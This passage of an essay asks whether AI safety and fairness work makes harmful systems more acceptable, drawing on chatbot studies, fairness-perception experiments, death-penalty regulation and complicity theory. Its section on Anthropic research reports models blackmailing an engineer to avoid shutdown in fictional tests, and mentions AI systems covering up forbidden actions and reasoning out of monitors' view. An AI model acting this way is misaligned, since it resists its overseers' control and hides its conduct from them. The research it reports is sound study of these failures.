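The assigned conditions had modest and mixed effects. People using the voice versions at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than those using text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness and less dependence than freely chosen ones. Most clearly, people who used the chatbot more each day, in whatever form, tended to end up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

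That pattern doesn't prove that chatbots make people lonely. The trial randomized the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and a person who is becoming lonelier may well turn to a chatbot more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it. Participants also used it lightly, averaging about 11 messages each per day, far fewer than in the invented app.

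A better test of a harmful objective would randomly assign users to one of two models with different objectives, as in the comparison suggested for the companion app, and follow both groups for several months. The operator would have to agree, because only the operator controls which model each user gets.

Even when developers study large numbers of conversations, they are measuring the model's replies rather than the effects on users. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 real conversations to see which values Claude expresses, for instance whether it leans towards emotional warmth or rigour. A study like this could show that a new version had become warmer, but finding out whether its users were sleeping less would require asking them.

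### Whether safety work makes a risky product sellable

Some critics worry about harmlessness training even when it works, because it lets a company sell a product that would otherwise be too embarrassing or dangerous to release. Anthropic's models are a fairly clear example. In April 2026 the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Two months later it put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with the safeguards described above. These safeguards seem to have been a condition of the sale. Whether that was bad depends on how well they work and on what people do with the model when no safeguard applies.

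In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, considered a broader version of the worry, that RLHF had sped up progress towards dangerous systems by making AI more useful and profitable. He answered that RLHF mattered less to profits than people supposed, because training a model to imitate good dialogues worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF sooner or later anyway. He also argued that research on harder safety problems needed the basic method first. His "wild guess" was that this work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

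Christiano responded to the objection that RLHF covers up problems by arguing that developers would otherwise hide the same problems with cruder fixes, and that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study them. He also thought it unwise to hold back AI by keeping it bad at what people want, which he compared to opposing a simpler tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

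A commenter on the essay disagreed about investment. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and the commenter thought that RLHF was almost the only thing that set it apart from earlier models and that its release had perhaps brought $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano gave more credit to the free and convenient chat interface and to improvements in the underlying model. He eventually accepted that $10 billion was plausible as a share of the $200 billion to $500 billion that the commenter thought the world was investing in AI. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release.

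Both sides were guessing, and most of the exchange was about speed. A smaller disagreement, about what had held back earlier chatbots, bears directly on selling a harmful product. The commenter argued that controversial remarks had been the biggest problem, and that RLHF gave developers fine control over what a chatbot says, including a way to prevent such remarks. Christiano thought the earlier chatbots had failed because the models behind them were much weaker. If the commenter is right, harmlessness training removes a major commercial obstacle for the companion app as well as for a tutoring program.

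The tax comparison doesn't settle that case. It appeals to people who think that taxes pay for something worth having. Someone who objects to a particular product can reasonably decline to make it run more smoothly without wanting AI in general to stay useless. Christiano also doesn't defend all work with that label. In the essay, he rejects any vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on safety, and asks researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure.

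"Safetywashing" usually refers to a different problem, presenting ordinary improvements in AI as improvements in safety. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with a single measure of their general ability. Many safety scores rose closely with ability, so a company could report progress on them just by training a bigger model. Other benchmarks didn't follow this pattern, and more capable models scored as less safe on a test of dangerous knowledge. The paper recommended using safety benchmarks that don't closely track general ability.

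More recent work suggests that developers can improve safety separately. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, while largely preserving a model's general ability. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained for, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each.

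So the gains were not just the result of better general ability. But a fix that preserves a model's abilities also leaves the operator's product intact. The companion company could use such a method to make its model less flattering and still reward it for the time users spend with it. These methods also need a benchmark for the failure they target, and because a benchmark scores what a model writes or does, it is poorly suited to measuring users' lost sleep.

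### Models that might object to the purpose

The harmlessness training described so far treats a model as something that produces text for people to judge. A developer could instead try to give the model its own values, hoping that it will refuse to serve a bad purpose even when each reply looks fine. Anthropic's constitution is partly an attempt at this. Under it, Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them. A model that had absorbed these values might recognize what the companion app was for.

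The best evidence on whether such training works comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In earlier tests set in fictional scenarios, researchers had given models a goal and an unethical way to pursue it. Models from several companies, including Claude, sometimes chose the unethical option, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* traces Claude's behavior mainly to a gap in its harmlessness training, nearly all of which had consisted of chats with a user. That training had been enough for a chatbot, but it didn't prepare the model to act by itself with email and other tools.

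They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of fictional dilemma:

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining the unethical option | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

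Showing the model the right action helped only a little, but adding the reasons helped a great deal. In the last row's examples, a person has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Although these examples look quite unlike the test, Kutasov and colleagues needed only about a twenty-eighth as much of this material to match the larger set. The model trained on them also did best on a broader set of safety tests, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to pass one test. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

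This is encouraging, but the tests check only whether the model will blackmail, sabotage or frame someone to achieve a goal it has been given. None checks whether it would refuse a bad goal. In one transcript, a model with the new training considers blackmailing a manager who is about to shut it down, and decides that this would be wrong. It then reasons that the company's new leaders have different priorities, and that this is their right.

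That deference is partly deliberate. The most effective instructions Kutasov and colleagues used to generate their examples described an AI that argues loudly against rules it finds unjust but leaves the final decision to humans. A model with that character might tell the companion company that its objective is bad for users and then keep the users talking. The restraint is defensible because nobody elected the model, just as nobody elected the auditor, and a model that sabotaged businesses it disapproved of would be dangerous in other ways. But the model's objection then helps only if someone at the company is willing to act on it.

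The effects of the training may also not carry over to the product. In one test, Claude behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The values therefore seem partly tied to a particular character, and a companion app gives its model its own character. The company in the example also trains its model further, rewarding it for the time users spend on the app. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning bad behaviour when training rewards that behaviour.

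Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside the models, has investigated incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The team's job is getting harder because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

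The two accounts can both be right. In experiments on older models, Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carry over to new situations much better than others. Lindsey describes how shaping a model's character has often turned out. On either account, operators and auditors can't assume that a model will object to a bad purpose just because its developer trained it on good reasons. They would have to test for that objection directly, for example by telling the model what the app maximizes and seeing what it does.

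### Limits on what customers may do

Developers can also forbid certain uses in their contracts. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department, which wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Unlike a fairness metric or an output filter, a contractual limit of this kind applies to the customer's aim, even when every output is harmless.

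Such limits have their own weaknesses. The developer has to know what the customer is doing, which is difficult when the work is secret. A customer who is refused can look for another supplier, and a government can punish a developer for refusing. The limits may also vary between customers. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models, and that some models it builds for specialized uses don't fully fit it. A list of forbidden uses, such as the EU's, also doesn't cover purposes that nobody thought to include.

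*Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) describes another dispute in 2026, over safeguards Anthropic built into Fable 5 that made it less effective at some machine-learning work. The documentation said that users would not be able to see these safeguards, unlike those for cybersecurity and biology. AI researchers were furious, and Anthropic eventually backed down. For Fable 5.2, it instead held back the model's skills in the areas most likely to speed up AI development, and announced this at launch. In November, some users still accused Claude of silently sabotaging their projects.

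Anthropic's stated purpose was to slow a dangerous technology, but the same limits also hold back people who might compete with Anthropic. Breunig sees no need to choose between the two explanations. A filter also has an objective that somebody chose, and the people subject to the filter can dispute that objective only if they know the filter exists.

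## Whether fairness work makes a harmful practice more accepted

Good test results helped persuade officials in Amsterdam and managers at OpenAI, but these people were running the projects and wanted them to work. Critics who say that fairness metrics legitimize harmful systems usually have a wider audience in mind, including voters, judges and the people the systems make decisions about. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people respond to fair procedures, and more recently to fair algorithms. Most experiments on algorithms record opinions within minutes, so it helps to compare them with the history of the American death penalty, which courts have been trying to make fairer for fifty years.

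### The fair process effect

People accept a bad outcome more readily if they think the procedure behind it was fair, which psychologists call the fair process effect. John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, ran some of the earliest experiments on it. Students played a business game in which one side was accused of spying on the other, and a mock hearing settled the matter. They rated the hearing as fairer, and were happier with the verdict, when each side had its own advocate, even if they lost. The psychologist Tom Tyler found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984. Those who had dealt with the police or the courts judged these institutions more by whether officials had treated them fairly than by whether they had got what they wanted.

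Kees van den Bos and colleagues suggested in the late 1990s that people judge an outcome by the procedure because they often can't tell whether the outcome itself is fair. In their experiments, the procedure mattered much more when participants didn't know what others had received than when they did. People turned down by a lender's model usually know nothing about the other applicants, so the effect should be strong there.

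A procedure can seem fairer even when it can't change the outcome. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind and colleagues, some students could comment on a work target only after the experimenter had set it, and others couldn't comment at all. Those who could comment still thought the process was fairer than the others did. Robert MacCoun, who reviewed this literature in 2005, called procedural fairness a double-edged sword. It helps a decent court keep the peace, but it also lets an authority placate people with a respectful hearing when it ought to give them a better outcome.

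This effect may have limits. In a 2001 study, Linda Skitka and David Houston asked people to judge the death of a murder defendant who was either executed after a trial or killed by a vigilante before one. The procedure made little difference to whether people thought the outcome was fair when they were sure the defendant was guilty, and mattered mainly when they were unsure. Tyler has disputed how far strong moral views override concern for procedure, but if Skitka and Houston are right, a fair procedure mostly wins over people who haven't made up their minds about the outcome.

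It is also unclear how much of this research applies to fairness metrics. The students in these experiments had an advocate or a chance to speak, but equal error rates provide neither, and most people will not know the rates are equal unless someone publishes the result.

### Experiments with algorithms

Much of the research on algorithms is about what people consider fair. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) covers 39 empirical studies with more than 25,000 observations in total. Twenty-three of the studies were done in the United States, and eleven concerned criminal justice.

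In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) recruited 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and told them that an algorithm would decide which of them earned a qualification for better-paid work. Some workers saw error rates of about 6 per cent for every group, while others saw very uneven rates, such as 2.6 per cent for men and 10.7 per cent for women. Each worker then received a random pass or fail and rated the algorithm's fairness on a seven-point scale.

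Uneven error rates lowered the rating by 0.41 points, while failing lowered it by 1.04. The workers also read different accounts of who had built the algorithm, how open the organization was about it and whether staff reviewed its decisions. These accounts explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings, though workers who read that the organization published details of its algorithm reacted more strongly to uneven error rates.

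This is some evidence against the idea that a good fairness score makes people content with a bad result. But all the workers saw either even or uneven error rates, so the experiment can't show whether even rates raised the ratings or uneven ones lowered them. Critics who worry about legitimation need to know whether even rates raised them.

The same problem affects the headline result of *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users* (Draws, Szlávik and colleagues, 2021). The researchers told 489 people about a banking app whose users' balances grew by 20 per cent a year, compared with 10 per cent for other customers. Then they showed them separate figures for men and women. In the most unequal version, men's balances grew by 35 per cent and women's by 5 per cent, so women would have done better without the app. Trust fell about as much among men as among women, although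 the men didn't think they would benefit less. Only this version differed significantly from the one with equal figures.

The participants who saw equal figures are more informative because they had said whether they would use the app before seeing the figures. Of those 124 people, two changed their answer from no to yes and one changed from yes to no. People who had already said yes could not show any increase in support, so this understates the possible effect. Still, learning that the app treated men and women equally persuaded almost nobody to use it. In each of the two most unequal versions, between 16 and 23 of about 120 people decided against using it.

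*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a good result can raise support. Its 1,193 participants, all US residents, read about an algorithm that helped companies choose whom to interview or helped courts decide whom to release on bail. Some read nothing about how it treated different groups. Others read that it treated everyone equally, favoured historically marginalized groups, or favoured historically privileged ones. The table gives the change in support compared with participants who read nothing about group treatment, on a scale from −3 to 3.

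| What participants read about the algorithm | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| It treats all groups equally | +0.59 | +0.81 |
| It favours marginalized groups | −0.34 | −0.90 |
| It favours privileged groups | −1.43 | −1.27 |

The gain for the bail algorithm is about half a standard deviation, a fairly large effect for a one-sentence description. All the changes in the table are statistically significant except the −0.34. As in the other studies, bad news affected people more than good news did.

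A real audit is less persuasive than a flat statement from researchers, because people have to trust the auditor. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. One group learned that a reliable agency had certified the adviser's processes as unbiased. The certification had almost no effect on trust or on how much money people invested, compared with no information. Whether the investment then made or lost money mattered far more.

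Other studies of labels disagree. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one that found more trust in labelled AI and another that found no increase. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" didn't change how people judged particular scenarios, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent.

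Tausch and colleagues mention an idea that could reconcile these results, which is that labels help only below a certain level of trust. People may already have assumed that an investment app was unbiased, so they learned little from a certificate. Many Americans suspect bail decisions of racial bias, so a promise of equal treatment addresses a worry they already have. If this idea is right, fairness results will raise support most for the systems people distrust most, such as those used by police and welfare offices. But even there the gain may be too small to win people over, as it was with the right of appeal in the Max Planck study.

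### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

These studies vary how fairly an algorithm treats people, but not whether its purpose is good. Lima and colleagues came closest. They told some participants that hiring or bail decisions had long discriminated against marginalized groups, and this had no significant effect on support for any of the algorithms. But an algorithm that treats groups equally appears to solve that problem. A participant could accept everything they were told and still think it right to jail people based on a forecast, as long as courts treated groups equally.

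They also asked people how fair hiring or bail decisions in general would be if their country used the algorithm. This is close to what critics want to know, because it concerns the practice and not just the tool. The paper omits the analysis for lack of space, but the data are public, so someone could do it relatively quickly.

A better experiment would vary the purpose and the audit separately. Participants might read about a model that forecasts which defendants will miss their court dates, which courts could use either to offer them reminders and free transport or to jail them until trial:

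| Use of the forecast | No audit mentioned | Passed a bias audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders and transport | a | b |
| Jail until trial | c | d |

Here a to d are the average support for each use of the forecast. The critics claim that d is greater than c, which would mean that the audit raises support for the harmful use. This can be true even if the audit raises support for the helpful use more. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points on the scale that Lima and colleagues used, the researchers would need about 250 people in each cell, or 1,000 in all. They would need about twice as many to detect a difference of that size between the audit's effects on the two uses.

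Even if d is greater than c, this wouldn't show that the audit misled anyone, because a person whose only objection to pretrial detention was racial bias has a good reason to support it more after a sound audit. The researchers should therefore ask participants beforehand what they object to, and afterwards what they think the audit covered. It would be worrying if people who object to jailing anyone on a forecast softened their view, or if many participants believed the auditor had checked whether jailing was justified.

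Such an experiment would settle whether fairness work makes ordinary readers more accepting of a harmful practice over a few minutes. It couldn't show whether an audit leads a court to keep a practice for ten years longer.

### The death penalty returns under new rules

Lawyers for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund challenged death sentences across the United States in the 1960s, partly because courts imposed them in a discriminatory way. By 1967 they had stopped executions. In 1972 the Supreme Court struck down the existing death penalty laws, largely because they gave juries no guidance about which of the many eligible defendants to sentence to death. Only two of the nine justices thought the punishment was unconstitutional in every case.

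States responded by writing new laws, and in 1976 the Court approved three of the five it reviewed. Under those three, a jury could impose death only if it found at least one listed aggravating circumstance. The Court struck down the other two, which made death automatic for certain crimes, and required juries to consider each defendant as an individual. It said juries could no longer "wantonly and freakishly impose the death sentence". Executions resumed in 1977. Harvard Magazine (2016) describes the new system as an experiment in regulation that no country had tried before.

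In 1995 the law professors Carol and Jordan Steiker argued that the Supreme Court's death penalty rules were intricate but demanded little, so states' choices of whom to execute remained arbitrary and discriminatory. Yet in their view, the volume of law made it look as if judges had the problem under control. The Steikers partly blamed this appearance for the rising number of death sentences and executions.

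Carol and Jordan Steiker (2012), in *Entrenchment and/or Destabilization?*, describe several ways this reassurance worked. Many Americans assume that a practice is acceptable if the Constitution allows it, so the 1976 decisions weakened the moral case against executions. The Court also overturned many individual sentences, which made people think the death penalty was overregulated. State governors began to leave decisions about sparing prisoners to the courts and granted clemency less often than before 1972, although the courts mostly didn't examine whether a particular execution was justified.

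The fall in clemency is probably the best evidence, because it concerns what particular officials did with a power they still had. But governors might have become less merciful simply because crime was rising and voters wanted harsher punishment. The evidence on public opinion is weaker. Gallup's polls show support for the death penalty rising from 50 per cent in March 1972 to 66 per cent in April 1976, a few months before the Court approved the new laws. Violent crime and anger at the 1972 decision, rather than fairness rules, can explain much of that rise.

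### How the same rules made executions rarer

By 2012 the Steikers had changed their minds about where regulation was leading, and concluded that it had contributed to the sharp fall in death sentences and executions since about 2000. They still thought that the same rules had strengthened the death penalty for their first two decades.

The requirement to consider each defendant as an individual was expensive. At first, many states paid defence lawyers very little, and the lawyers made little use of the requirement. Over time, a group of lawyers came to specialize in cases under the new rules, and professional standards came to include investigating a defendant's whole life, including medical history, schooling and family. Prosecutors had to prepare for much longer trials. Appeals also lengthened, and states that had once executed people within weeks or months of sentencing now took years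 or decades. By 2010 California had more than 700 people on death row, each costing about $100,000 a year more than an ordinary prisoner.

Delay also gave lawyers time to discover mistakes. Under the old system, many of the prisoners they proved innocent would already have been executed. These cases damaged public confidence as complaints about arbitrary sentencing had not. The rules even provided a standard for judging the whole project a failure. Justice Harry Blackmun, who had voted to uphold the new laws in 1976, announced in 1994 that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death", because regulation had not removed the arbitrariness and discrimination it was supposed to.

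This account is plausible, but fairness rules may explain only part of the fall in death sentences. The Steikers themselves think the biggest single cause was the spread of life imprisonment without parole, which gave juries and prosecutors a severe alternative. States mostly adopted it because they wanted harsher sentences in general.

The figures since 2012 support half of their forecast:

| Period | New death sentences | Executions |
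|---|---|---|
| 1994–96, yearly average | 314 | 44 |
| 2009–11, yearly average | 98 | 47 |
| 2025 | 23 | 47 |
| 2026 | 12 by mid-year | 40 by 3 December |

Death sentences have continued to fall. In the current count by the Death Penalty Information Center (2026), a research group that takes no position on abolition, they peaked earlier, at 325 in 1986, but have fallen just as steeply since. Executions peaked at 98 in 1999 and fell to 11 in 2021, but rose again to 47 in 2025, the most since 2009. *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (Death Penalty Information Center, 2026) reports 12 new death sentences by the middle of this year, eight of them in only four states. *Executions and Stays 2026* (Death Penalty Information Center, 2026) lists 40 executions so far this year, more than half of them in Florida.

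In Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026), the center's director, Robin Maher, attributes last year's rise to the Trump administration's enthusiasm for the death penalty and to state officials who gave in to political pressure. Delay may have made this possible, because it left thousands of people on death row whom juries had condemned in harsher times. A determined governor can therefore schedule many executions even when juries hardly ever choose death. In 2012 the Steikers thought the Supreme Court might soon abolish the death penalty, but it hasn't.

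Public support for the death penalty was 52 per cent in Gallup's polling last October, which NPR (2026) describes as the lowest since 1972. After half a century of regulation, support is therefore not much higher than when regulation began, though regulation may have affected it in between.

### The withdrawal of the model rules

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts model laws, had written much of the original design. Its 1962 Model Penal Code listed aggravating and mitigating circumstances to guide juries in death penalty cases. In 1976 the Supreme Court cited this list as evidence that juries could be guided, and many states copied from it.

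In 2009 the institute withdrew that section of the code, citing obstacles to ensuring "a minimally adequate system for administering capital punishment". The Steikers had written the study that the institute commissioned on the question, so the withdrawal was not independent confirmation of their views. The institute also declined to call for abolition and took no position on capital punishment itself.

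The withdrawal is a weak test of the claim about legitimacy. If the model rules had sustained public acceptance of the death penalty, withdrawing them should have weakened it. But by 2009 the rules had been part of state law for more than thirty years, and states didn't need the institute's approval to keep them. Illinois and Connecticut abolished the death penalty over the next three years, but the withdrawal may not have been the reason, since New Jersey and New Mexico had done so before it, and cost and wrongful convictions were already changing legislators' minds. It seems that an expert body can help a practice get started by endorsing its procedures, but that withdrawing the endorsement later has much less effect.

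### Cheap reassurance and expensive rights

Older reforms of the death penalty didn't undermine it as the post-1976 rules eventually did. In the nineteenth century, states moved executions from public squares into prisons, and later replaced hanging with methods that were supposed to hurt less. Opponents of the death penalty often supported these changes, as did supporters who feared that ugly scenes would turn the public against it. The reforms cost little, made the killing harder to see, and left states free to execute as many people as before.

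Laws that hid executions from the public could still fail when information got out. An 1889 Minnesota law required executions to take place in private, early in the morning, and restricted what newspapers could report. Almost two decades later, a sheriff misjudged the length of the rope at a hanging, and deputies had to hold the man up while he strangled. Newspapers published the story anyway, the governor recommended abolishing the death penalty, and the legislature did so in 1911.

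On the Steikers' evidence, a reform is more likely to undermine a practice if it has these features:

- It adds a cost each time someone uses the practice.
- The people subject to the practice, or their lawyers, can enforce it.
- It brings mistakes to light.
- Officials have an acceptable alternative to turn to.

Engineers usually add a fairness constraint once, and after that it requires no extra work for each decision. The people affected rarely see the metric's result and usually can't demand a better one. A gap of zero between groups also doesn't identify which individuals the system has wronged.

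Suppose a welfare office flags 1,000 people a year for fraud, half of them wrongly, and recovers $2,000 from each of the other 500, or $1 million in total. A $50,000 annual bias audit would cost 5 per cent of that, and only 0.5 per cent if the programme grew tenfold. Now suppose everyone flagged has a right to a hearing with a lawyer, which costs the office $1,200 per person. The hearings would cost $1.2 million, more than the office recovers, and their cost would grow with the programme. To break even, the office would need at least 60 per cent of its flags to be right. The hearings would also show the office which flags were wrong.

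New York's hiring law offers little more than reassurance, because an employer needs only one audit a year however many people its tool rejects, and those people have no right under the law to have their applications reconsidered. The DNA audits that led judges to exclude evidence put more of a burden on the practice they examined, because defendants could use them in court.

Expensive rights burden useful programmes as well as harmful ones. Legislators can also weaken them, as Congress did in 1996 when it restricted federal courts' power to review death sentences. And they may harm the people they are meant to protect. Prisoners on death row now often spend decades in near-solitary confinement, a punishment that no jury chose and that hardly existed when executions followed within months of sentencing.

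### Why the claim is hard to test

The Steikers' change of mind illustrates Narayanan's caution that it is hard to test whether small improvements prevent deeper reform, since nobody could observe what would have happened to the death penalty without the rules. Both are careful scholars who studied the same rules for decades. In 1995 they thought regulation had entrenched the death penalty, but by 2012 they thought regulation was wearing it down. Someone who looked only at executions between 2021 and 2025 might return to the 1995 view.

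One country's history with one punishment is also a weak basis for predictions about algorithms. The death penalty attracts committed lawyers, constitutional litigation and constant press attention, and few welfare models or hiring tools do. Without those lawyers, the costs that eventually built up might never have appeared, and the first two decades, when the punishment became entrenched, would be a better guide to what happens with algorithms. But a city can drop a model much more easily than a state can repeal a punishment. Amsterdam dropped its model within months of a bad pilot.

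Researchers could get better evidence by comparing places that introduce audit requirements at different times. If passing an audit makes a practice more accepted, employers under a new requirement would be likely to use screening tools more, or keep them longer, than similar employers elsewhere. Researchers would need to know which employers use the tools, and for how many decisions, before and after the requirement begins. New York's patchy published audits don't include this information.

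## Deciding whether to help make a harmful system fairer

Engineers and auditors have to decide whether to work on a system long before researchers can measure how audits affect its future. In the earlier example, a welfare office's fraud model wrongly flags 8 per cent of honest claimants in group A and 4 per cent in group B. Suppose the office asks an engineer to close the gap and an outside auditor to certify the result. Both think the office is wrong to run every claimant through a fraud model, but they know that good work would spare some innocent people an accusation. Whether they should accept depends on what makes a person complicit and on what their work would lead to.

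### Who shares the blame

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz developed an account of complicity for cases in which no individual makes a difference. About 8,000 airmen took part in the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, and the city would have burned just as badly if any one of them had been absent. Kutz thinks they are all accountable anyway. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes his principle that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" they make. Accountability can take forms other than prison. A post on Peter Levine's blog, *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, suggests that the airmen, unlike someone who had stayed at home in Iowa, owed responses such as regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with Germany.

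Kutz also discusses people whose jobs look harmless. An engineer designs control modules for a company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, does research in a university laboratory with Defense Department money and says she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the department's larger project, so she takes part in that project however she describes her role. The welfare engineer might similarly claim to work only on error rates, but the office pays for better error rates because it wants to run the model. By Kutz's standard, the welfare engineer and the auditor are both accountable for the screening, even if the office would have screened just as many people without them.

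This standard is better at identifying who bears some responsibility than at measuring how much. It treats an engineer who prevents hundreds of false accusations much like one who makes the model run faster. It also depends on intention, so an engineer who joined only to protect innocent claimants could deny intending to take part in the screening. Lawson (2013) would remove that defence by blaming people who knowingly participate in a collective harm. But this could include the office's cleaners, who also know what happens there, depending on what counts as participating.

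Others think that people are complicit only if they contribute causally to the wrong. Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that an accomplice makes a difference through the principal, the person who commits the wrong. Someone who lends a burglar tools is an accomplice if the burglar uses them, even if the burglar could have got in another way. If the tools don't help at all, lending them may still be wrong, but it isn't complicity. So an auditor whose certificate helps the office get its budget approved may well be complicit, but an auditor whose certificate nobody reads is not.

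Whether the engineer is complicit depends on which wrong is in question. If the engineer raises group A's cut-off, the model falsely accuses 400 fewer people and nobody new, so it is hard to call the engineer an accomplice to today's false accusations. If the wrong is screening people at all, the engineer contributes to it only if the better error rate helps the office continue or expand the screening.

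Gardner's view also makes refusing to help harder to defend. He thinks preventing wrongs is everyone's concern, so failing to stop another person's wrong can also make someone an accomplice. It usually doesn't, because people are much better placed to control their own conduct than anyone else's. But an engineer who could stop 400 false accusations by changing one number is unusually well placed, and would need a good reason not to change it.

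Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin also require at least a potential contribution. In *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), a summary of their 2013 book, they distinguish contributors from people who commit a wrong together and each bear full responsibility for it. The book begins with a young soldier in a war-torn country asking Lepora whether he should use condoms when he raped people. She said yes. Her advice is closer to the fairness engineer's work than making land mine parts is, because it makes a terrible act somewhat less harmful to the victim and may not make it more likely.

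Hugo Slim's review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, quotes their conclusion that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation". They set a low threshold for it so that people realize early on that they have a case to answer. After that, the blame comes in degrees. A blog post, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula, which in shortened notation is:

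blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the person's responsibility for contributing, which depends on how freely they acted and on whether they knew that they were contributing and that the act was wrong. B is how bad the principal's wrong is. C is the size of the contribution, including how essential it was, how close it came to the harm and whether anyone could reverse it. S is how far the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. With invented scores between 0 and 1:

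| | R | B | C | S | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who raises group A's cut-off | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Auditor whose certificate the office needs in order to expand | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 |
| The same auditor, who also hopes the screening will spread | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

Nobody can measure these quantities to one decimal place, and Slim calls the framework "a bit clunky". Oddly, as the last row shows, sharing a wrongdoer's purpose adds the same blame however bad the wrong is, because the second half of the formula omits B. But the list of factors is useful for explaining why the auditor might bear more blame than the engineer despite never having touched the model. It also covers people who are honestly unsure whether the screening is wrong, because R includes knowledge of wrongness, although ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have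 known.

The factors also help in judging engineers whose employers pressure them. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* classes an engineer who helps build an oppressive system under threat of dismissal as complicit. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is also complicit, but bears no blame because R is zero. The threat of dismissal would make the engineer's R lower than a volunteer's, but probably not zero, because losing a job is less serious than being shot.

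### A judge in the SS

Kutz doubts that someone like Miriam could sincerely keep claiming that she only works in the lab. Pauer-Studer objects that some people deceive themselves very successfully, and proposes asking instead whether a person's description of their job fits the institution they work for.

Her example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS's own courts. From 1943 Morgen investigated embezzlement in the concentration camps and killings that were "illegal" because they fell outside official orders. He had the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz arrested for 2,000 murders, and took considerable personal risks. But he couldn't prosecute the mass extermination, because Hitler and Himmler were behind it. Himmler allowed the most prominent trial to go ahead to deter camp commandants from corruption. Morgen didn't want the SS to commit crimes, so Kutz's test of intention gives an unclear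 answer. Pauer-Studer considers him complicit because he claimed to be serving justice as a judge in an institution that made justice impossible.

An auditor who professed to protect claimants' rights would have a similar problem if the programme itself violated those rights and the office could ignore every finding. Few welfare offices are like that, and none is like the SS. Claimants can usually appeal to independent courts, and elected officials can close the programme. Even in Morgen's case, the mismatch between his job and his description of it doesn't settle whether he should have left. If fear of prosecution restrained some commandants, a few prisoners may have lived because he stayed. Pauer-Studer's test seems better at exposing a bad excuse than at deciding whether someone should leave.

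### "Someone else would do it"

The engineer may reply that refusing is pointless because the office would hire another engineer. Gardner considers the same defence from an arms dealer whose competitors would supply the same weapons. The dealer might be right that the total number of arms sales wouldn't change, but he still has to justify his own. He can cite his competitors' sales as a justification only if he went into the business to prevent them, and arms dealers generally don't have that motive.

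Katz likewise argues that buying from a company that does wrong can contribute causally to a harm that would have happened anyway. On both views, an engineer can contribute to a harm even if someone else would have done the same work.

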